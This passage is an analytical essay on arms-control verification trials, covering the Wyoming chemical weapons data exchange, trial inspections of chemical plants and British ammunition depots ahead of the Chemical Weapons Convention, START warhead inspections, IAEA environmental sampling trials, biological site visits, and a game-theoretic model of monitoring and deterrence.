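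In March 2018 a nerve agent nearly killed Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter in the English town of Salisbury. Britain identified it as A-234 and accused Russia of using it. The OPCW confirmed the chemical's identity, rdnewsnow reported. Russia denied involvement and argued that Western countries had learned to make the agent after the Soviet collapse.

### Did Moscow have to declare them?

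The memorandum did not define a chemical weapon itself. The parties agreed to use the terms of the draft convention as it stood on the day they exchanged data, when delegates in Geneva were still arguing about them. The final convention counts any toxic chemical or precursor as a chemical weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose, and the drafts of the period took the same approach. Under such a definition, a new poison made for war is a chemical weapon even if no official list includes it.

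If the Soviet Union had a military stock of Novichok in 1989, it should therefore have named the chemical in Phase I and included its weight in the total. The same applies to binary components. The American draft listed them in detail, including an alcohol mixture that the drafters considered "non-critical", so Moscow could hardly have claimed that nobody expected them.

A small research stock is a harder case. A government may keep toxic chemicals to develop masks and antidotes, and the final convention allows it up to one metric ton of the most dangerous ones. The American draft listed research stocks only above one ton. The United States seems to have thought it could leave out smaller amounts, and the Soviet Union could have used the same argument to leave out a few kilograms of A-234. That excuse would have been weak if the chemists were developing a weapon, but it is hard for outsiders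 to prove their purpose.

Russia had less room for argument in Phase II. The memorandum required it to declare every laboratory and test site used to develop chemical weapons since 1946, with no minimum quantity. If Russia left out the places where Mirzayanov's colleagues developed and tested the new agents, it broke the agreement. But it had to give only each site's location and the nature and general scope of its work, so it could have listed the right laboratories without mentioning the new agents.

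In a second report, *Status of U.S.-Russian Agreements and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994), the GAO noted the US government's concern about Russian work on binary weapons but concluded that Russia was not violating its existing obligations. Neither the CWC nor the 1990 destruction agreement was in force, and the Wyoming memorandum required disclosure but did not prohibit anything.

### Why inspectors could not settle the question

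Even if American inspectors had found exactly 40,000 tons at the seven storage sites Russia declared, they would not have learned whether Russia had an eighth site or a laboratory with a new agent. An accurate inventory might even have made the rest of the declaration look more reliable than it was.

To test whether a declaration is complete, a government needs a source of information that the host does not control. The United States had its intelligence estimates and the statements of Russian scientists, and its main doubts came from those rather than from the visits. Challenge inspections at undeclared sites could have checked that information on the ground. Ten inspections are too few to search a country the size of Russia at random, but they may be enough to follow up good leads, such as the location of a secret laboratory given by a scientist who worked there. Washington gave up those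 inspections about six months after the *Moscow News* article appeared.

Even with access to the right laboratory, inspectors might not have been allowed to identify Novichok agents in the samples they took. Under the CWC, a state that receives a challenge inspection may limit sample analysis to the chemicals on the convention's lists and their breakdown products, and Novichok agents were not on the lists at the time. Russia's resistance to American instruments in 1994 suggests that it would have used every such limit.

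### The agreement to destroy the weapons

The 1990 agreement to cut each country's stock to 5,000 tons required both countries to stop production once it took effect and to destroy at least half of their stocks by the end of 1999. Inspectors would stay permanently at the destruction plants and could visit storage sites every year. The two sides also promised trial challenge inspections at undeclared facilities and gave themselves six months to work out the details.

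The agreement relied on the Wyoming data, so any gap in the data would have weakened the agreement too. Suppose a country owned 50,000 tons and declared 40,000. It could destroy 35,000 tons in front of inspectors and appear to reach the limit of 5,000 while keeping 15,000. Keeping the 10,000 undeclared tons would have violated the agreement, but inspectors who followed the declared stock would not have seen them.

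The agreement also let each country keep 500 tons until a special conference, to be held eight years after the CWC took effect, decided whether enough states had joined. The GAO reported in 1991 that only the United States and the Soviet Union supported this. Developing countries saw it as letting others keep weapons that they themselves had to give up. Bush dropped the idea in May 1991, and Moscow readily agreed.

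The agreement never took effect. The two sides missed their December 1990 deadline for inspection procedures. They soon settled most of the technical points, but Moscow wanted to convert its weapons factories to civilian use instead of destroying them. Russia had often made weapons and ordinary chemicals in the same plants, so demolition would have destroyed working industry. Negotiators reached a compromise in March 1993, but the Russian government rejected it. The verification protocol was still unfinished in January 2003, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003), a fact sheet from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that escorts foreign inspectors in the United States.

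The failure created a problem for the CWC because planners had assumed in the OPCW's budget that Americans and Russians would do most of the inspecting at each other's weapons sites. The Senate committee warned in 1994 that without the agreement, the OPCW would have too few inspectors and the United States would lose its guaranteed access to detailed inspection data from Russia.

### Rehearsal or false reassurance?

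The US government presented the exchange as a rehearsal. *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996), an official fact sheet, says the inspections gave useful experience to the commission preparing for the CWC. FAS adds that the US On-Site Inspection Agency, which led the American inspections in Phase II, learned things it could use under the convention. These claims are plausible but modest. Inspectors practised entering a foreign weapons site, and officials found out which instruments a host would refuse. The GAO concluded in 1994 that the convention had not benefited as much as the two governments had planned, because so much of the work came late.

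Phase I, which took place during the drafting, probably helped more. It showed that the two countries with the largest stockpiles would disclose tonnages and locations. It also gave Washington early warning that Russia could not afford to destroy its weapons. By early 1994 the United States had pledged $55 million to help, and the two governments had agreed that an American contractor would draw up a plan.

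Critics of the CWC saw the same record as a reason to distrust Russia's signature. *The chemical weapons coverup*, an opinion article from the American ratification debate, argued that Russia was probably still developing new weapons to get around the treaty. The Senate committee, which was less hostile to the treaty, worried that Washington's repeated concessions on inspections could set a precedent for enforcing it. The aid for destroying Russia's old weapons may have made officials more reluctant to press the issue. By law, that aid was conditional on Russia complying with its arms control agreements, so once the CWC was in force, a formal finding that Russia was developing binary weapons would have stopped the aid.

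The exchange gave the United States little false reassurance. The intelligence committee published its doubts two and a half years before the Senate voted on the CWC, and it proposed that the president either certify the Russian data as complete or report on the discrepancies. Governments without their own intelligence on Russia were in a weaker position, because they knew about the exchange but had no right to see the data. Publishing the doubts did not resolve them. According to *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a briefing for Congress (Bowman, 2002), the United States withheld a certification of Russian compliance in April 2002 while it was still seeking information about the new agents.

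## What did trial inspections of chemical plants teach?

The Wyoming memorandum dealt mainly with existing weapons. A global ban also had to stop governments from making new ones, possibly in ordinary chemical factories. Starting in 1988, states negotiating in Geneva rehearsed inspections at their own plants and military sites. They found that a small team could check a cooperative plant in one to three days without halting production, but that the plant's records were not enough to rule out secret production.

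### Why the ban had to reach civilian industry

Some chemicals that factories make for peaceful products, such as pesticides, can also go into chemical weapons. Bernauer adds that many modern plants could quickly switch to weapons production, so inspectors might have to monitor thousands of installations worldwide.

The draft convention sorted chemicals into schedules, or lists, by the risk they posed. Schedule 1 covered warfare agents and chemicals very close to them. Schedule 2 mainly covered ingredients of those agents that also had civilian uses, and Schedule 3 covered chemicals that posed a risk but that industry makes in large quantities. The early trials concentrated on plants that made Schedule 2 chemicals. These plants would be open to regular inspection.

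No existing inspection system offered a close model. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, but it tracks only uranium, plutonium and thorium, which are easier to detect because they are radioactive. In *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greco (1991) pointed out that chemical inspectors would have to deal with a very large number of substances and a wide range of equipment. He thought the treaty might carry a higher risk of leaking confidential information than any earlier arms control agreement.

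### How the rehearsals began

In summer 1988 the Geneva committee on chemical weapons proposed that interested states hold national trial inspections. According to France's report on its own trial, in a volume of Conference on Disarmament documents (1989), the committee wanted to know whether the rules in the rolling text could realistically establish that declared plants were not being used for prohibited purposes. A Swedish working paper of September 1988 supplied a common format. The French and American reports follow it almost heading by heading, from the inspectors' mandate to sampling, anomalies and the effect on the plant, so delegates could compare results from different countries.

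The trials were also supposed to get private companies used to official inspections. *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* (Lewis, 1989) reports that at a March 1989 news conference, Pierre Morel of France, the chairman of the negotiations, named six states that had held trials: the United States, Sweden, Hungary, Italy, the Soviet Union and Brazil. Up to 15 more were planning to. His list omitted West Germany, which had held a trial on 9 February.

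The Conference's documents from 1989 to 1992 include at least 42 reports of trials. Seven date from 1989, including one that Australia (1989) submitted in April and the Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial inspection* (1989), which describes a test of a proposal for extra checks outside the routine system. The Conference on Disarmament (1990) lists 17 for that year's session. The United States (1990) and Switzerland, in its *National trial inspection* (1990), each submitted another. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1991) lists 13, and its 1992 report of the same title lists three.

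| Session | Reports on challenge inspections | Reports on routine or unspecified inspections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 1990 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 1991 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| 1992 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All | 21 | 21 | 42 |

Some reports cover more than one inspection, and adding the early trials in Sweden, Hungary, Italy, the Soviet Union and Brazil would raise the total to at least 47. From 1990, more than half of the reports dealt with challenge inspections, the part of the treaty that delegates disputed most. Diplomats told Lewis that China, India and Brazil considered the American plan for unlimited challenge inspections too intrusive. But a government could rehearse routine inspections without accepting the rest of the plan. Brazil was among the first six states to hold a trial, and India reported one in 1990.

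### The inspection at Gallipolis Ferry

The American trial took place on 21–23 February 1989 at a plant in Gallipolis Ferry, West Virginia. Akzo Chemicals, a subsidiary of a Dutch company, owned the plant and had volunteered it. The plant made dimethyl methylphosphonate (DMMP), a flame retardant on Schedule 2, from trimethyl phosphite, a Schedule 3 chemical. It turned some of the DMMP into another flame retardant on site.

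The American report, also published by the Conference on Disarmament, describes long preparations. Officials first visited the plant on 5 and 6 December 1988. They and Akzo then negotiated a facility agreement that specified which drawings and records the inspectors would see, which equipment they would examine and where they would take samples. The two sides set the inspection date three weeks in advance, and Akzo adjusted its schedule so that the plant would be making DMMP when the inspectors came.

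A chemical engineer from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency led the six-member team. Three other members came from the Defense Department, and two were engineers from Akzo itself.

1. At an opening conference of about an hour, the inspectors presented their credentials and their plan, and a plant representative explained the safety rules.
2. The team spent about two hours touring the declared areas, which were used for production, storage, laboratory work and waste treatment. It then revised its plan.
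3. Two inspectors took about three hours to work out a material balance for 1988, tracing the trimethyl phosphite from delivery to finished product. They spent another eight hours on the daily logs of the main reactor, which gave them a second estimate of DMMP output.
4. Other inspectors measured the vessels and compared them with the suppliers' specifications. They also looked for the special safety equipment that a plant would need to make extremely toxic chemicals.
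5. Plant staff took samples of feedstock, product, reactor contents and waste water at the inspectors' request. They also took soil and wiped walls, beams and equipment for traces of earlier production.
6. On the last half-day, inspectors spent three hours on the logs of two more reactors. They could then account for all the time that the three reactors had been running or idle.
7. The inspectors presented their findings at a closing conference of about half an hour.

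Recorded production matched the declaration to within the 1% error allowed for weighing, and the inspectors saw no sign that anyone had diverted DMMP or its feedstock. They found four discrepancies, all with innocent explanations. The plant had started one batch in one year and finished it in the next. Someone had calculated capacity from average instead of maximum output. Some of the equipment differed from the engineering drawings, and the staff used safety procedures for toxic materials that nobody had mentioned at the opening conference. Inspectors should therefore expect irregularities even at a compliant plant, including some that look like signs of weapons production.

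The trial cost about $100,000 in all, including more than a year of planning. Akzo's share was about $10,000, mostly for its managers' time. The inspection took 15 working days of the inspectors' time, and writing the report took 30. The inspection hardly disrupted the plant's operations, but according to the report, it might have slowed or even stopped some of them with less cooperation.

### Could the records rule out secret production?

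To draw up a material balance, inspectors add a plant's feedstock deliveries to its opening stock and subtract its closing stock. They use the result to calculate how much product the plant should have made. If the plant declared less, some of the feedstock or product may have gone elsewhere.

Even the 1% error at Gallipolis Ferry could matter in arms control. At a plant making 2,000 tons a year, it would amount to 20 tons. The operator could then divert several tons, and inspectors could not distinguish the loss from a weighing error.

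The American team was more worried about production that did not appear in the accounts. A company could make extra DMMP and record the reactor as idle or as making an unlisted product. It could also keep two complete sets of books, though that would take more work. The report concluded that visits alone could not confirm which Schedule 2 chemicals a plant had made, or how much. It recommended developing tamper-indicating instruments that would run between visits and measure temperature, flow or the composition of the output. The instruments might also alert the inspectorate automatically to anything unusual.

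West Germany drew a more optimistic conclusion from its trial of 9 February. Five inspectors spent one day at a unit in a large chemical complex. The unit made a Schedule 2 chemical and about 30 other products. The inspectors compared the declared quantities with sales lists, storage papers, weight cards and parts of the plant diary. In their report, they argued that records in a large chemical company depend on one another in so many ways that significant falsification was practically impossible in this case. They did not extend this conclusion to small firms or isolated plants.

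The German argument suggests that falsifying an existing record would be difficult. It is weaker against batches that nobody recorded, and this plant had ample opportunity to make them. It made the chemical for only a few weeks a year, had about ten times the capacity it needed and could switch to another product within a week. A company hiding extra batches would still have had to buy the feedstock and ship the product without leaving records elsewhere. That is probably harder in a large company, but the trial did not test this.

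A French trial came closer than the one at Gallipolis Ferry to testing whether inspectors could catch a violation. Nobody staged a violation at Gallipolis Ferry, so that trial mainly tested whether inspectors could carry out the procedure. In March 1989 the managers of the French plant deliberately diverted a small amount of an intermediate, a chemical made on the way to the final product. The three inspectors had two days and detected the diversion. The plant's representative explained it as an undeclared sale to meet market demand, as a real violator might have done. The result is encouraging, but one staged diversion is little evidence of how often inspectors would catch a company that had prepared its accounts to deceive them.

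The American and West German teams also had trouble deciding where the inspected plant ended. Pipes and tanks connected it to other equipment, and other units on the site could have made the same chemical. The American inspectors visited only the declared areas, although the site had three other operating facilities. The Wyoming inspections had a similar weakness on a national scale, because they covered only sites the host had listed. West Germany suggested tracking quantities across the whole complex, which might give better evidence than a closer look at one unit.

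### Samples and equipment

Sampling could reveal some things the records left out. A wipe from a wall or a pump may contain traces of a chemical the plant made before the inspectors arrived, but testing for them takes time and good instruments. The Americans sent all their trace samples to a Defense Department laboratory and concluded that the treaty's inspectorate would need its own laboratory for the most precise results. They split each sample into four parts and sealed them, and found that they also needed a secure container for transport.

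Sampling largely failed at the French plant. The inspectors had planned to have product samples analysed on site, but the plant's laboratory could not fit the work into its schedule. They took air samples instead, and the results arrived only after the inspection. The results supported the inspectors' conclusions, but if they had revealed a nerve agent, the team would already have left. France recommended giving the inspectorate mobile laboratories.

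West Germany found a quicker method that also protected the company's secrets. The inspectors combined all their samples and tested the mixture for phosphorus, arsenic, sulphur, chlorine and aromatic compounds. According to the plant's managers, none of the legitimate samples should have contained any of these. Common chemical warfare agents contain at least one of them. Nerve agents contain phosphorus, for example, and mustard gas contains sulphur and chlorine. The inspectors found no trace of a Schedule 1 chemical, and they did not need to fully analyse what the company was making. The method would not have worked at Gallipolis Ferry, because DMMP itself contains phosphorus.

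Even safety helmets could cause difficulties. Akzo's insurance rules required particular protective equipment, which the company supplied. According to the American report, foreign inspectors would probably prefer to use their own, but insurers might not allow this. The report suggested agreeing on common standards.

### How did companies protect their secrets?

The West German company and the inspectors divided the company's confidential data into two categories. The inspectors could read the first, such as quantities and plant diagrams, but the papers stayed locked up at the plant. They could not see the second, which included the temperature, pressure, additives and duration of the reaction. These details would help a competitor, and both sides considered them unnecessary for verification. The company covered the names of its suppliers and customers and showed only the countries to which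 it had shipped the chemical.

The French rules were stricter. The inspectors wrote in numbered notebooks, which the plant collected at the end of each day. A plant representative had to check any message before they sent it outside. The plant also hid its prices. Even so, the inspectors had enough information to find the diversion.

At Gallipolis Ferry, the drawings and operating procedures stayed on site, though the inspectors took some confidential calculations away for their report. The Americans concluded that real inspections would require companies to disclose much confidential information. They wanted rules against leaks, with penalties and liability for financial damages.

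These concerns carried over into the treaty, though the trials were not their only source. France had proposed a separate annex on confidentiality in 1989, before it reported on its trial, and by 1991 the rolling text contained a draft of one. Greco describes an accompanying proposal for four categories of information, with the most restricted category barred from leaving the inspected plant. All three trials had kept information in locked storage at the plant, but the 1988 rolling text already provided for this. The trials therefore probably did more to show that such storage was workable than to originate the idea.

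The American demand for financial liability was less successful. Under the 1991 draft, the head of the inspectorate could punish staff who leaked secrets and, in serious cases, remove their immunity from legal action. But the draft exempted the organisation itself from liability, so a company whose process was leaked to a competitor might see the inspector punished without recovering its loss.

Facility agreements also started in the 1988 rolling text, which included a model. Governments practised adapting the model to real plants during the trials. Both the American and French reports emphasised the initial visit, when the two sides settle what inspectors will need to see. The Americans also wanted every agreement to allow some random sampling, so that a plant could not predict the whole inspection. Chemical companies liked the agreements because they could include protections specific to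 each plant. But negotiating them was expensive, and in 1991 Sweden proposed doing without them so that inspectors could cover more plants. The final convention kept facility agreements but does not require one for every industrial site.

### British practice challenges at ammunition depots

A routine inspection gives the host time to prepare, but a challenge inspection starts with an accusation and may take inspectors to a military base that has secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. In 1988 Britain began practising challenge inspections at its own military sites to see whether it could answer such an accusation without exposing those secrets.

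The first took place in October 1988 at a conventional ammunition depot covering about 20 square kilometres, with more than 200 storage buildings. Four inspectors had two days, and they could visit any part of the depot and pick cases of ammunition at random for staff to open. An official went with them, playing an observer from the accusing state.

The second, in March 1989, used a smaller depot of about 4 square kilometres. Neither site was especially sensitive, so the organisers declared some areas off limits or only partly accessible for the exercise. The hosts covered information displays and gave the five inspectors only a schematic plan. The inspectors first sealed the gates, then chose buildings and ammunition at random, took soil samples and checked the positions of drains and pipes against a chart.

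Britain's report identified problems that a routine factory inspection would not have revealed. With 48 hours' notice, a depot could ship out considerable quantities of ammunition before inspectors arrived. An advance party might therefore have to seal the site and watch traffic in and out, but five inspectors could not do this at a very large depot and also inspect it.

It was also hard to prove that a shell was not a chemical weapon. Handbooks could explain its markings, but markings are not conclusive and some handbooks are secret. An X-ray can show that a shell contains liquid, but it may miss certain powders and may reveal secret design details. The hosts could fire the shell if they had a suitable range. They could also cut it open with a small explosive charge, but that is dangerous.

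Partial access satisfied the inspectors on several occasions. Britain concluded that a host could cover sensitive objects and lock away papers, then let inspectors look at a covered object, touch it or see part of the cover removed, depending on how much evidence they needed. This became known as managed access. The report acknowledged that inspectors would need guidelines on how much covering to accept, since a host with something to hide would also want to cover it.

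Britain continued the trials at more sensitive sites. Greco reports that after four trials at military sites, Britain believed even nuclear weapons stores could be inspected without revealing secrets. Britain used random selective access there, which lets inspectors choose a sample of places to see instead of seeing everything. The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because British officials ran the trials and judged the results. A foreign team might have demanded more access or noticed more than its hosts intended.

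East Germany proposed a different method, in which inspectors would start with the least intrusive checks and go further only if those left doubts. The United States tested this in two trials in 1991. By then the draft inspection protocol included managed access, although delegates still disagreed about whether a host could refuse an inspection and who would make the final decision on access. The finished convention allows a host to cover equipment, log off computers and use random selective access. Britain's 1989 report had already suggested the first two.

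The British practice inspections probably influenced these rules more directly than the factory trials influenced the confidentiality annex, because they tested specific techniques that later appeared in the treaty. But Britain had proposed letting a host offer alternatives to full access in 1986, two years before the first practice inspection. A July 1991 paper by the United States, Australia, Britain and Japan also proposed requiring the host's approval for the site perimeter, which Greco calls the most criticised part of the paper. The trials helped by giving delegates limits on access that had already been tested.

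### Hosts inspecting themselves

In most of the trials, a state chose the site, wrote the scenario and selected the inspectors. Two of the six inspectors at Gallipolis Ferry worked for the company they were inspecting. The French inspection and monitoring teams included an engineer from the company that owned the plant. That plant made none of the scheduled chemicals and was only treated as producing them for the exercise. In West Germany, government experts acted as the international inspectorate.

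This arrangement was reasonable for a first attempt. Engineers who knew the process could explain the records quickly, and according to the American report, auditing those records required detailed knowledge of how a plant makes its chemicals. But the arrangement probably made the inspections look faster and friendlier than real ones would be. The West German team finished in a day partly because it had visited the plant only 16 days earlier. The team warned in its report that an international team arriving at short notice, without knowing the plant, would need longer.

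It also limited how much trust the trials could create between rival governments, which had only the host's word for the result. A few later trials brought in foreigners. Canada and the Netherlands held one joint challenge inspection, Germany and Britain two, and Poland and the Soviet Union one. All three pairs were allies or recent former allies, so none of these trials brought together the rivals whose suspicions the treaty would have to settle.

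### Inspections under the treaty

The convention took effect in April 1997, and inspections of the kind the trials had rehearsed soon became routine. Smithson's *Still Rudderless*, a critical review of the treaty's first two years, reports that the OPCW had carried out more than 500 inspections in 29 member states by mid-June 1999, including 120 at commercial plants.

None of those commercial plants was in the United States, which had not yet declared its chemical industry to the OPCW. Congress did not pass the necessary law until October 1998, and government agencies then argued over their roles. Smithson expected the declaration around the treaty's third anniversary. Some other members, including Germany and France, threatened to stop inspections on their territory until the United States submitted it. Ten years earlier the United States had published one of the most detailed trial reports,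 but that trial took place at a volunteer's plant, so it did not require a law obliging other companies to take part.

Some of the early disputes concerned matters that the first American trial had skipped. In that 1989 trial, the plant supplied the inspection equipment, and the organisers left out escorts and transport to keep the exercise simple. During an early OPCW inspection in the United States, the inspectors brought the wrong electrical adapter. Their American escorts refused to lend them one or let them buy one nearby, because it would not have been approved equipment. In another case, officials turned away equipment because the name of its sealing tape did not match the inspection papers. Smithson, whose account relies partly on anonymous interviews, also reports that American officials became more cooperative at some later inspections and even lent equipment.

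By mid-1999 no state had used a challenge inspection. One possible reason, which Lewis had reported ten years earlier, was that neutral countries did not want to challenge their neighbours, because asking for an inspection could amount to accusing them of cheating. The trial inspections could not show whether governments would overcome that reluctance, since the host had agreed to each one in advance and nobody was really under suspicion.

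## When does a trial lead to a working treaty?

The trials described so far look successful partly because the TTBT and the CWC both entered into force afterward. Anyone arguing that trials work would therefore choose these trials as examples. Governments also tested verification for long-range missiles, nuclear safeguards, biological laboratories and dismantled warheads, and several of those efforts did not lead to a working treaty.

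Entry into force is also a low standard for a working treaty, which should at least let the parties carry out the checks they agreed to. By mid-1999 the CWC had 125 members, and nine countries had closed or destroyed more than 60 poison gas factories. But Smithson describes inspections that worked badly even in the United States. Inspectors wanted to put tamperproof tags on chemical munitions to track them from the bunker to destruction. American officials allowed only three tags per storage building, even in buildings that held two different agents, and refused to let inspectors weigh bulk containers.

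### Counting warheads before START

On 23 September 1989, the day they signed the chemical weapons memorandum in Wyoming, Baker and Shevardnadze also agreed on trial verification measures for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). START was to cut the missiles and bombers that each country could use to strike the other's territory. Bush had proposed in June that the two sides start practising verification before they finished the text. They had already agreed on ceilings of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Emphasize Verification Measures at New Missile Talks in Geneva*.

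Satellites could count missile silos, but one missile can carry several warheads under its nose cone. Inspectors therefore had to look under the cone without learning how the warheads worked. START let the host cover the warheads while inspectors counted them. Before the treaty was ready, the two sides practised warhead inspections on real missiles and showed each other their heavy bombers.

The inspectors knew the warhead limit they would be checking. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990) reports that, as of July 1990, the two sides had agreed on a quota of inspections to confirm that no missile carried more warheads than the number set for its type at the 1987 Washington summit.

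One clause in a side agreement to START can be traced directly to the trials. When the presidents signed the treaty on 31 July 1991, their foreign ministers signed an agreement to exhibit weapons to each other within 240 days, without waiting for ratification. An unratified agreement could not give visiting inspectors diplomatic immunity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements* explains that the drafters instead promised them "special protection", wording they took from the trial verification experiments. The exhibitions were due by late March 1992, more than two and a half years before START entered into force on 5 December 1994, and their results counted towards the treaty's requirements.

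The finished treaty had 12 forms of inspection and more than 80 types of notification, according to the chief American negotiator's closing speech in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1991). The trials probably helped with that detail, but both governments had stronger reasons to finish. The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1989–1992, Volume XXXI, START I, 1989–1991* records that the Soviet Union stopped linking START to limits on missile defences at the Wyoming meeting. In February 1990 two senators warned Bush that Congress would not pay for the remaining new missiles and bombers without a breakthrough in arms control. A year later, with the Soviet economy in steep decline, Bush told his team to hurry.

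### Looking for undeclared nuclear work

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had been checking declared material for years. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that the United States had also missed the programme's extent. Iraq was already required to declare all its nuclear material, so the agency needed better ways to find material that a state had not declared.

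In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, named for its two-year deadline for producing proposals. Member states volunteered their sites for field trials of fuller declarations, visits at very short notice and environmental sampling. In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces inside a building or collect soil, water and plants nearby. A laboratory can then find microscopic particles of uranium and measure their enrichment. Particles of weapon-grade uranium would be hard to explain at a plant that has declared only reactor fuel.

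In 1995 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board let inspectors start using the measures that existing agreements already allowed. The others required new legal authority, so in May 1997 the board approved a model agreement to provide it, the Additional Protocol. More than 140 states have since brought a protocol into force, but each state decides whether to accept one. Iran signed in 2003, never ratified, and stopped applying the protocol in 2021.

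Few people suspected volunteers such as Sweden and Australia of building a bomb, so the field trials did little to create trust between rivals. The trials showed what the new techniques could detect and what a host would have to do to accommodate them. This was enough for the Additional Protocol because the members had long accepted both the rule against building a bomb and the inspectorate.

### Visits to biological sites

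The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no verification system. In February 1992, President Boris Yeltsin announced the end of Russian biological weapons research. According to FAS, the United States, Britain and Russia agreed in September of that year to share information and visit each other's sites.

The arrangement opened non-military sites first. American and British teams visited Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994. Russian teams then visited American and British sites, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. Access to military sites, which raised the most serious suspicions, depended on further rules that the three governments never settled. The visits had stopped by the mid-1990s.

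More visits of the same kind might not have helped. The convention forbids biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so visitors could see what a plant was able to make but had to guess what its owners intended. Both sides left with suspicions they had no agreed way to resolve. The experience reportedly also made American drug companies more opposed to inspections.

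A wider effort ran alongside the visits. In 1993 a group of government experts reported on 21 possible verification measures, including on-site inspections, and the next year the convention's members set up a group to draft proposals. During the negotiations, several governments held practice visits at vaccine plants and laboratories, and Britain and Brazil held one jointly. The organisers generally reported that visitors could find out something useful without learning commercial secrets.

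In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, saying it would not help catch violators and would put national security and business secrets at risk. The negotiations collapsed. The practice visits had been designed much like the chemical ones, with cooperative hosts who mostly judged their own success. The visits gave Washington little reason to think the same procedures would expose a government hiding a weapons programme.

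### Instruments without a rule

The Trilateral Initiative, which began in September 1996, faced a more manageable technical problem. Russia, the United States and the IAEA wanted the agency to confirm that plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons stayed out of new ones. Viktor Mikhailov, who had led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada in 1988 and was now Russia's atomic energy minister, launched the initiative with the American energy secretary and the head of the IAEA.

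Inspectors could not examine the material freely, because its shape, mass and composition could reveal how the weapon worked. Engineers therefore designed an information barrier. Detectors measure a closed container and send their readings to a computer inside a shielded box. The box shows inspectors only whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapon-grade and whether there is more than an agreed amount. The host has to be sure that the box leaks nothing else, and the inspectors have to be sure that nobody has rigged it to show a pass.

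By September 2002 the partners had prototype equipment and a model legal agreement, and they declared the work finished. Neither government ever placed material under the arrangement. No treaty required them to, and they had not agreed on how much material to submit or for how long.

A shorter trial on the Black Sea had much the same result. In July 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, partners in the seismic project in Kazakhstan, took American scientists aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*. The scientists held a gamma-ray detector against the launch tube of a cruise missile and identified the uranium and plutonium in its warhead. A Soviet neutron detector aboard a helicopter also detected the warhead from tens of metres away. The Soviet Union wanted to limit such missiles at sea, but the United States opposed limits, and START did not include the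 missiles. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, each side would make only a political promise to declare its total every year and keep it to 880 or fewer.

### What a trial can change

A trial can measure an instrument's error, as the JVE did for CORRTEX and the seismic formula. This matters when a government has delayed an agreement because it doubts the instrument. In the Black Sea trial the detector worked, but Washington mainly objected to the limit itself.

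Trials also improve drafting by exposing details that negotiators are unlikely to think of otherwise, such as insurance rules for helmets or the legal status of a visiting inspector. These details rarely decide whether governments want a treaty, but they can delay one or make inspections unpleasant once it is in force.

Legislators and officials at home may need persuading too. The JVE gave the Bush administration a measurement from its preferred instrument that it could show the Senate. But a trial can give opponents arguments against a treaty, especially if only one side opens its sites. In the early 1990s, some Russian reformers told the Federation of American Scientists that they would personally accept warhead verification without a matching American commitment, but they feared that conservatives would accuse them of selling out Russian security.

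A trial can persuade only people whose stated objection is their real one. If van der Vink and Paine are right that American administrations did not want to stop developing weapons, even a perfect instrument would not have produced a complete test ban in the 1980s. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, likewise asks why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how to enforce what they agree.

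### The conflict between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman think governments often want limits but cannot find a safe way to check them. In their model, one state could arm secretly and another wants to be sure it doesn't. Monitoring has to make cheating risky enough to deter it, without revealing so much else that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal.

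The first requirement can be written as an inequality. Leaving out a small discount for delay, it is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects it if it hasn't yet succeeded. G is what the cheat would gain from the new weapons, k is the cost of trying, and S is the largest reward the other side could offer for compliance. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, which includes losses after successful arming because a new weapon soon becomes known. The right side is what the cheat can expect to gain.

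As an invented example, suppose an attempt to arm has a 20% chance of success and reduces the cheating party's payoff by 1 unit. Success would bring that party 30 units, while compliance brings 10. Monitoring then has to detect cheating at least 37.5% of the time to deter it. If the new weapons were worth 50 units instead, the required detection rate would rise to 87.5%. Inspectors would need much more access in the second case, and the host might not be able to accept that.

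A trial can inform both sides of this choice, since the visitors learn how much they can detect and the host gets some idea of how much it has exposed.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how a change in procedure can reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them at its own sites. It later offered continuous monitoring at a single missile factory. Smithson describes how a machine that the Americans installed at Votkinsk, in Russia, X-rayed two narrow slices of each railway canister leaving the plant. This was enough to rule out a banned missile without showing the full design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had concluded that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two governments reached this agreement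 without a joint trial like the JVE, so a trial is not essential even between rivals.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections of presidential palaces and of the office responsible for Saddam Hussein's personal security. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam feared inspectors would help the United States overthrow him. The fear had some basis, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Many American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had weapons. A state that refuses a trial may therefore be hiding a violation or protecting something else at the same site.

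Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral monitor that would report only whether a state had complied. The United Nations inspections in Iraq show that this is difficult even for an international body. The Trilateral Initiative's information barrier applied a similar idea to an instrument, which each side still had to trust.

### Costly signals

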